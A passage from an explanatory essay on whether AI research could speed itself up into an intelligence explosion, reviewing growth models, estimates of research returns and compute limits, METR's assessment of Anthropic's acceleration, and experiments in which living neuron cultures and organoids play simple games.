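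Ord proves that a stepwise loop can make A infinite by a finite date only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many steps fit into a limited period, and the gains must add up to infinity, so that A passes every level.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so they meet the condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Their sum takes 12,367 steps to pass 10, yet it grows without limit. With these times, even a loop that multiplied A by 2^A at every step would have no infinite point. If the nth step instead took 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, a loop that added just 1/n to A at each step would have one. A finite total time matters more here than the size of the gains, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that larger gains in one generation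 do not necessarily make the next one shorter.

So once steps take time, an exponent above 1 is not enough to produce an infinite point. Li and colleagues reach the same result by adding a fixed delay between finding an idea and putting the improved AI to work. Any delay, however short, removes the infinite point, but improvement can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, an AI that had improved a hundredfold would reach a total improvement of ten-thousandfold after about six months and a hundred-millionfold after about a year.

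Generation times seem unlikely to keep shrinking towards zero. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, which suggests that AI could keep speeding them up. Ord thinks generation times would eventually stop falling. Changes to the software around a model are the quickest, but their gains probably run out soon. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up while generation times fall, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off.

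### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where modern AI research began, published an early calculation of this kind. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he assumed the cost of computing halved every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years, and faster still as the number of artificial scientists grew.

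In Solomonoff's equations, the size of this workforce became infinite at any positive level of spending. If yearly spending was enough to match the whole human community at the initial prices, this took 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51, so cutting spending a hundredfold lengthened the time less than fivefold. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he expected the workforce to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the case with a tenth of the spending.

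In Ord's simpler version of the idea, the first doubling of computing speed takes 24 months. The artificial researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 12 months, the third 6, and so on. These times add up to 48 months, at which point the speed is infinite.

If the loop has a floor, so that no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, and the speed at month 48 is only 32 times its starting value. After that it grows sixteenfold a year. The next table shows what two insights would do to this loop. One doubles the starting speed, which also halves the time the first doubling takes. The other leaves the starting speed unchanged but cuts the floor to a month and a half.

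| | Month 48 | Month 60 | Month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month floor | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Speed doubled at the start | 8,192 | 131,072 | 2.1 million |
| Floor cut to 1.5 months | 64 | 16,384 | 4.2 million |

The doubled start has an enormous effect because it skips the first 24 months, which are the slowest. The loop then stays exactly two years ahead of schedule, but it still grows sixteenfold a year. The lower floor changes nothing until month 45 and has only doubled the result by month 48. But this loop now grows 256-fold a year, and before month 72 it overtakes the one that started twice as fast.

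### When a jump alone could be enough

In these models, a single insight starts an explosion only if it changes the loop itself, for example by raising p from below 1 to above 1. For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the generation times must also keep shrinking fast enough. An insight that improves the AI without changing the loop only raises its current level or lets it sooner reach a level it would have reached anyway.

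There is an exception if the loop has stalled. The growth equation assumes that A is always rising, but self-improvement might level off at, say, A = 8, even though an AI past 10 could keep improving. An insight that doubled A would then carry it from 8 to 16, and growth would resume. Von Neumann's threshold would work this way, and most present attempts at autonomous self-improvement do level off quickly. But human researchers also improve AI, so the insight would be decisive only if they could not get A past 10 by ordinary work. Otherwise it would only save them time.

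## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Growth models show what a self-improvement loop would do if its exponents had particular values. Finding out whether AI research has such values takes evidence about researchers, experiments and computers. The case for an accelerating loop has four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. Better AI does it better.
3. The resulting gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ones.
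4. No other input, such as compute for experiments, runs short first.

If all four are true, AI progress accelerates even if nobody adds researchers or chips. AI already does some AI research, so most of the dispute is about how much it helps, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and whether compute will run short.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes only ordinary improvements in software, not an insight or a sudden jump in ability. An insight would matter to its argument if it made a false premise true, for example by letting researchers learn as much from small experiments as they now do from large ones.

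### Chalmers's version and Thorstad's objections

David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) sets out the best-known philosophical version of the argument. It has two steps, from human-level AI to AI that surpasses every human, and from there to AI far beyond us. The first step relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust it to get more intelligent children. Neural network training fits the definition well so far, since developers have repeatedly got better models by adding compute and improving the data and algorithms.

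The second step needs a stronger assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first AI. But as in Good's argument, growth stalls if the improvements shrink fast enough. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns unlikely, because small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing comparable. This example is weaker than it looks, because Turing worked on a problem that was still unsolved, while a slightly more intelligent successor would have to work on the problems he left.

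David Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes this growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping the number of components on a chip doubling at a regular pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. Finally, he expects bottlenecks, because a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part.

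The chip example favours an explosion. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over four decades, while research effort doubled only about four times. That makes the returns to research, r, about 5. If the chips had done the research themselves, with a workforce that grew in line with their density, each doubling would have come faster than the last. Many other industries have had much lower returns, so chips don't show what to expect from AI. But they do show that ideas can get much harder to find without stopping a loop, as long as the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

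The objection about linear performance depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, rise by about the same amount each time computing power doubles, so exponential growth appears as a straight line on that scale. Growth with an exponent p above 1 would still curve upwards. If p is 1.5 and A starts at 1, A has doubled twice by time 1, more than eight times by time 1.9 and 15 times by time 1.99.

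Thorstad's objection is stronger if research ability also rises only with the number of doublings, since the feedback would then be very weak. A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that the same computers could run more copies of a more efficient AI, even if each copy is hardly any cleverer. This reply depends on whether more copies can make up for the small gain in ability.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made a similar case against rapid self-improvement in 2014. He argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. He also pointed out that Intel's engineers had long used computers to design better chips without causing an intelligence explosion. But Intel's feedback loop lacked an important part, because its chips improved the engineers' tools without producing more engineers.

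### Testing AI's judgement as a researcher

AI agents are good at writing and running code, so the main doubt about the first premise concerns their judgement. In the summer 2026 study that Salvaggio relies on, agents were bad at noticing when an approach had failed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement separately by comparing 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent wrote and ran all the code on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing per attempt.

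The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert attempt took 20 hours of computing and the model's took 10, the model counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

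The quality of the models' final solutions improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no acceleration. The two results are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows over time. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the rest. A model that reaches that final score in 20 hours is twice as efficient, even if it then improves no further. Such a model would save a company a lot of compute without necessarily finding anything the company's experts would have missed.

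Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had another Claude model sort 540 of the submitted solutions by how far they departed from published work. Many combined or modified known methods, but none had a major component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' solutions contained no such inventions either, so this isn't evidence that the models were less inventive than people working under the same limits. But it shows that an AI can become a very efficient experimenter without the kind of insight the scenario requires.

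The test leaves out some of the hardest parts of research, because the problems came ready-made and a program scored each solution quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from luck. Those experts measured how much a result varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller gain, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

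### How much each improvement helps

The second premise requires better models to be better at improving AI, which doesn't follow from being better at other tasks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* notes that a system can keep producing better agents by the same fixed procedure. In that case, its ability to make improvements has not grown.

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. From a similar figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes the code is as good and as concise as before. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the typical answer was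 that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR saw reasons to doubt even that estimate.

Anthropic's staff have given a higher estimate of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings.

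Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much each gain in AI ability would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that one more point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

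Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. If it only doubled productivity, each added a little over 4%. Reaching 15% per point would have taken a ninefold increase, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think it is getting stronger, since recent models have helped research far more than early ones did, and an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest few.

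Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at tasks with a clear score, including much of the work of making algorithms more efficient, but improves slowly at everything else. They suggest that such a system might discover how models could learn from few examples and update their own weights while in use. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad. An insight like this is close to the scenario's central event, but they offer it only as a possibility.

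### Estimating the returns to research

In the simplest model, the third premise is true if r is above 1. Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate r from two growth rates. If efficiency has improved at a steady percentage rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. If both tripled every year, r is 1.

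Estimates of past efficiency gains vary widely. The following table uses several that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and assumes that research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.14 |
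| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.6. Companies publish little about how many of their staff do research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute goes to running AI researchers. The method also assumes that extra AI researchers will affect progress as extra human ones did.

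Eth and Davidson concluded in 2025 that r is probably above 1. They relied mainly on two estimates for language models. One was that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, and the other was that the cost of running a model of given ability had halved about every 3.6 months. The first leaves out improvements made after pretraining, while the second includes cheaper hardware, so they settled on a doubling time of about six months for both kinds of efficiency. They also looked at a study of algorithms outside AI, in which close to half the types had hardly become more efficient in decades, while about a quarter had taken less than a year on average to double in efficiency. The next approach to AI therefore may not improve as quickly as the present one.

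Other estimates are mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The last two come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who argued in 2025, writing for Epoch AI, that the debate needs experiments. Their estimate for language models ranges from 1.07 to 3.21. More analysis of the same records is unlikely to narrow these ranges much, because they include no period in which research effort changed a lot while everything else stayed the same.

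### Separating ability from numbers

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work a given amount of compute can do.

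An intelligence explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit overall progress. Taking on new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same compute over more work. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and both returns must be above 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and under Tadepalli's assumptions each doubling automates about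 60% of the work that still needed a human. This gives estimated returns of 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range for each input, both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. This figure depends on which ranges one considers plausible and on the model being right, so it isn't a 49% chance of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. An explosion occurred in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

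If this is right, an insight that made AI researchers much cheaper to run would do more to keep AI research speeding itself up than one that let them take on new kinds of research. The scenario usually involves the second kind of insight, one that gives AI a new ability.

The capability estimate is the more fragile one. It assumes that a model that can do tasks of a certain length can do all shorter ones, but some short tasks, such as deciding whether a result was luck, are hard for current models. It also relies on only 96 test tasks, mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

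### How fast progress could become

In the first year, whether r is slightly above or below 1 may matter less than how much AI speeds up research initially. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what happens once AI can replace every researcher at a company. It assumes 30 AI copies for each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labour, with compute held fixed. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software would at first improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.

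They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so a speed-up of 8 would bring the first doubling in about 11 days. The pace after that depends on r. These examples use an illustrative λ of 0.3, which allows for fixed compute. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after 11 months if nothing else limited it. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last. Efficiency would still double 19 times in the first year, compared with four times at the old rate, so the year could look very much like an explosion to anyone outside the company, even though progress was slowing.

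The full simulation also caps how good software can get, at somewhere between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the starting point. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress will be compressed into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years will be. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers because several inputs are partly guesses.

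They do rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless there is a major change in approach. The simulation assumes smooth trends, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a change is. It does suggest that the loop claim and the insight claim should be judged separately. Ordinary feedback could plausibly make AI progress three or even ten times as fast, but a transformation within days or weeks would also need an insight.

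### Whether compute would run out

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and most of those experiments need a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI suddenly supplied 900 times as much labour, the new AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

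How serious this is depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, each piece of research needs labour and compute in a fixed proportion, and extra labour alone is useless. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A standard formula for the combined research input is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

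where L is labour and C is compute for experiments, both starting at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(LC). The table shows what happens when labour grows 900-fold and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research input grows by | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time (no growth) | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 30 times | none |
| 2 | 240 times | none |

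So the same number of AI researchers could be almost useless or enormously valuable. If σ is below 1, the gains from extra labour have a limit, and an explosion based on labour alone must stop. Forethought assumes a σ of 1 in its simulation. In the main attempt to measure σ, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in 2025 found values from about 0 to above 1, depending on how they modelled research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Even a precise estimate from past data would leave doubts, because no company has had 900 times as much labour for the same amount of compute.

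Researchers' own estimates are more optimistic. Five researchers estimated how much faster overall AI progress would be with the workforce that Forethought describes, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, averaging 5. When asked about each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, they gave estimates that averaged 14. In other interviews, researchers thought that having only a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. These answers are evidence against a σ close to 0, but they come from only a few people, who were imagining conditions far outside their experience.

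AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment. A model that reaches the same result with less than half the computing has, in effect, more than doubled its computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improving judgement alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Their test ran one experiment at a time on one chip, whereas frontier developers run many large experiments at once.

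The evidence that some algorithms help mainly at large scale raises a separate difficulty, because a company might run out of ideas that suit its existing compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, past a certain point, better algorithms bring no benefit until compute grows. But they also suggest that developers may have found ideas that suit growing compute because their compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for ideas that work at a fixed scale. We can't tell from past records how many such ideas exist, because compute has never stopped growing for long.

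Experiments could settle more of this question than theory can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

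Data and money could run short as well. Some gains from better training data, such as those from filtering web text, seem to be one-off. Local opposition has also slowed the supply of compute, stopping at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. That matters less to a feedback loop that runs on existing chips, but it would weaken the slower loop that depends on new ones.

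### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covers August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

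METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. That may mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that the company tunes its models less closely to standard tests than others do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

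METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and is progressing twice as fast with it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. This fits the suggestion that Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning caused some of the earlier speed-up.

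Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

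The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration plausibly due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. In a private version of the same document, the company put it just below 2 and said it might well be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

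The assessment found no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling of speed doesn't show that it will compound. A company that adopted useful coding agents would also speed up once and then continue at the new pace, as it would after an insight that raised k and left p unchanged. A loop with p above 1 would keep getting faster even with staff and compute held constant. Anthropic has been adding both, so even a second doubling would be hard to attribute to the loop alone.

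## What machines built with living neurons have done

A self-improvement loop could run on ordinary computers alone, but the hybrid version of the scenario also needs the tissue claim, that living neurons add an ability the software lacked. Researchers have tested this on a small scale by letting neurons control simple computer games. Some improved within minutes, sometimes after fewer attempts than a learning program needs. But they played poorly, and in two of the main experiments they had lost most of what they learned by the next session. They also depended on software that may have contributed to their performance.

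### How the loop works

Researchers grow the neurons on a chip called an electrode array, which records a brief electrical spike each time a nearby neuron fires. Most use a flat layer of cells called a neural culture, and some use a small lump of brain-like tissue called an organoid.

At each step of a game, software encodes the situation as electrical pulses. The neurons respond by firing, and software decodes their firing into an action. The neurons then receive feedback in the form of more pulses, whose pattern depends on how well the action turned out. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe the path from situation to action as a composition of three functions:

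y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the situation, e the encoder, b the biology, d the decoder and y the action. The encoder is applied first, then the biology, then the decoder. Both e and d are ordinary software, but b changes as the neurons adapt, so the same pulses may produce different firing a few minutes later.

Zhou and colleagues work at Cortical Labs, an Australian company that makes computers containing living neurons, and at the Honda Research Institute. In their game, an agent searches a six-by-six grid for food. A sensor reads −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The encoder turns this number into a pulse rate. With rates from 4 to 40 pulses a second, for example, the three readings become 4, 22 and 40. The decoder counts spikes in three other regions of the chip, which stand for turning left, moving forward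 and turning right. It corrects for how active each region usually is and picks the busiest. The neurons then receive regular bursts of pulses if the result is good and random pulses if it is bad.

If such a machine gets better at its game, the improvement could have come from e, b or d. Zhou and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder fixed during each trial, so any learning had to take place in the neurons. Other machines have encoders or decoders that learn too, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

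### DishBrain and Pong

The best-known of these machines is DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong, as they describe in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Each chip held about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones. The researchers signalled the ball's height by choosing which of eight electrodes to pulse, and its distance by the pulse rate. Firing in some regions moved the paddle up, and firing in others moved it down. According to Scientific American, the cells responded only to electrical signals, which the researchers converted into a picture of a game.

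The feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who took part in the study. It holds that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. The culture received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random pulses when it missed. If the theory is right, the neurons should come to fire in ways that avoid misses, even without a reward such as food or praise.

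Kagan and colleagues analysed 399 sessions. Living cultures played the game in 239 of them, and the other 160 were controls. In 80 controls the chip held only the liquid that cells grow in, in 42 a culture moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, and in the remaining 38 the paddle was moved by random numbers. Only the cultures that played had significantly longer rallies after the first five minutes than during them. The human cells began worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. But in the last 15 minutes both human and mouse cells had longer rallies than every control group.

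A further experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual regular and random pulses. For others, a miss brought a few seconds without stimulation before the ball restarted in a random direction. For the rest, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved during a session. This is the best evidence in the study that the cells were learning from the results of their actions, because cultures in all three groups could sense the ball. But the groups also received different amounts and patterns of stimulation, so Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions about feedback tentative.

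The learning was small and short-lived. Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, reported that DishBrain hit the ball only slightly more often than it missed. Kagan and colleagues also did not find robust learning from one session to the next over several days, and the cultures seemed to learn the game afresh each time.

The word "sentience" in the title caused more argument than the results. Most people take it to mean the capacity to feel, but the study defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In a letter to the journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers disputed the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. They also defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists as legitimate.

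Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense meant to be "deflationary", and denied trying to create a media sensation. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier work that the critics cited. They also proposed that papers in the field include glossaries and that researchers agree on a common vocabulary.

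A definition in the paper doesn't solve the problem if most readers see only the title. The definition is also very broad, since a thermostat that learns when a family comes home might satisfy it. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones better described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses" (Science Media Centre, 2022). The tissue claim doesn't depend on who was right about the word, because neurons could add a useful ability without feeling anything.

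### What it means to outperform an algorithm

Whether DishBrain learns well depends on what one compares it with. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared it with three standard reinforcement-learning programs. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so they gave each program 70. They trained 150 copies of each program and compared each program's average results with those from 174 sessions of human cells and 110 of mouse cells.

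The cultures made more hits per rally than any of the programs, and only their rallies became significantly longer after the first five minutes. But when Khajehnejad and colleagues let the programs train for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures.

"Outperformed" therefore means that the cultures were better after 70 attempts. This is a result about sample efficiency, or how few attempts a learner needs to reach a given performance, and doesn't show that the cultures were better at Pong overall. These programs start with random weights and at first act almost randomly, so they learn very little from 70 rallies, as Khajehnejad and colleagues expected. At the cultures' pace, 20,000 rallies would take about four days without a break. A program can play them much faster and keep everything it learns, while a culture that starts afresh in each session gains little from extra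 days.

The programs had other disadvantages. In one version, they received an image of 1,600 pixels and had to learn which pixels mattered. Khajehnejad and colleagues also tried simpler inputs. The simplest gave only the ball's position, much as the cultures received it, but it left out the position of the program's paddle, whereas the cultures' signal gave the ball's position relative to the paddle. The programs with simpler inputs also had no hidden layers, the intermediate stages that let a network learn more complicated rules.

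Other software might have done better with 70 rallies. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only some of the possible settings, and that programs that build a model of the game can learn from fewer attempts. They also tested a program based on Friston's theory, which learned faster than the standard ones. A programmer could also write the rule "move the paddle towards the ball", which needs no practice. The cultures' speed is still interesting because nobody gave them that rule, but beating three slow-learning programs doesn't show that neurons can do something software can't.

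### Organoids that balance a pole

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz connected organoids grown from mouse stem cells to a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. The organoid had to push the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. A brief lapse ends the attempt, whereas a Pong player who misses can wait for the next ball. *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, the university's news release about the 2026 paper, reports a success rate of 4.5% with randomly chosen training signals and 46% with signals chosen by a learning algorithm.

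In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a December 2024 version of the study, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues report 38 experiments on 16 organoids. In each organoid, they picked two neurons to receive the angle of the pole and two to control the cart. The organoid made repeated attempts for 15 minutes and then usually rested for 45. A 15-minute period counted as a success if the best tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds. They took this threshold from the top 1% of results by the best random controller they tried on a computer.

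The training signals went to other neurons in the same organoid. After a failed attempt, the software compared average performance over the last five attempts with the average over the last twenty. If the five-attempt average was worse, the software sent the organoid a burst of pulses. Under random training, it stimulated five randomly chosen neurons. Under adaptive training, it stimulated a pair, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm favoured pairs whose earlier stimulation had led to improvement.

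When Robbins and colleagues alternated the methods within the same experiments, 21 of 92 periods with adaptive training were successful (22.8%), compared with 3 of 68 with random training (4.4%) and 3 of 131 with no training (2.3%). Adaptive training reached about 45% only in separate experiments that used it throughout. The tenfold difference in the news release therefore compares different schedules, and the difference under the same schedule was about fivefold. The random signals also went to five neurons and the adaptive ones to two, so although the choice of signal probably matters a lot, the study can't show exactly how much.

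After 45 minutes of rest, performance fell back to where it had started. David Haussler, one of the researchers, suggests that long-term learning may need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn. For now, the algorithm can push the tissue's circuit into a useful state for a quarter of an hour. The machine's longer memory is in the algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of how well each signal works.

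### The navigation study

Researchers have usually chosen their pulses by judgement, without knowing whether a different strength or rhythm would work better. Zhou and colleagues searched for good settings on a much larger scale in their food-finding game. They varied the slowest and fastest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two settings for the speed of play. They had four options for each pulse rate and three for each of the other settings, which gave 1,296 combinations. The whole study used 26 cultures and took more than 4,000 hours.

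Zhou and colleagues first tested the combinations on 16 cultures in games of 30 steps. They then tested a shortlist of 64 on ten other cultures, repeating each test four times. These games had 150 steps, either in one run or in five episodes of 30 with two-minute rests between them. Twelve combinations produced consistent learning. The cultures did better with rests, and with the best settings they began to improve noticeably from the third episode.

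Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a common program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring. After the same number of steps, the cultures' score was 1.18 times the DQN's in the single run and 1.25 times in the five episodes. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' score.

The result is reversed when measured in time instead of steps. With the best settings, a culture spent two to four seconds on each step and then received feedback for twice as long, so 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes. The DQN had a single hidden layer of eight units, and an ordinary laptop could train it for 600 steps in seconds.

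An ordinary computer also uses less energy for a task this small. Zhou and colleagues measured the typical power use of the machine that keeps the neurons alive and communicates with them at 22.7 watts. They mention that a workstation with graphics chips may use around 600 watts, but a network of eight units doesn't need one. At 22.7 watts, a 20-minute session uses about 27,000 joules, while a 50-watt laptop running for ten seconds uses 500. Neurons themselves need very little power, so the comparison might change for a much larger task, but nobody has yet shown them performing one.

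### The risk in picking the best of many settings

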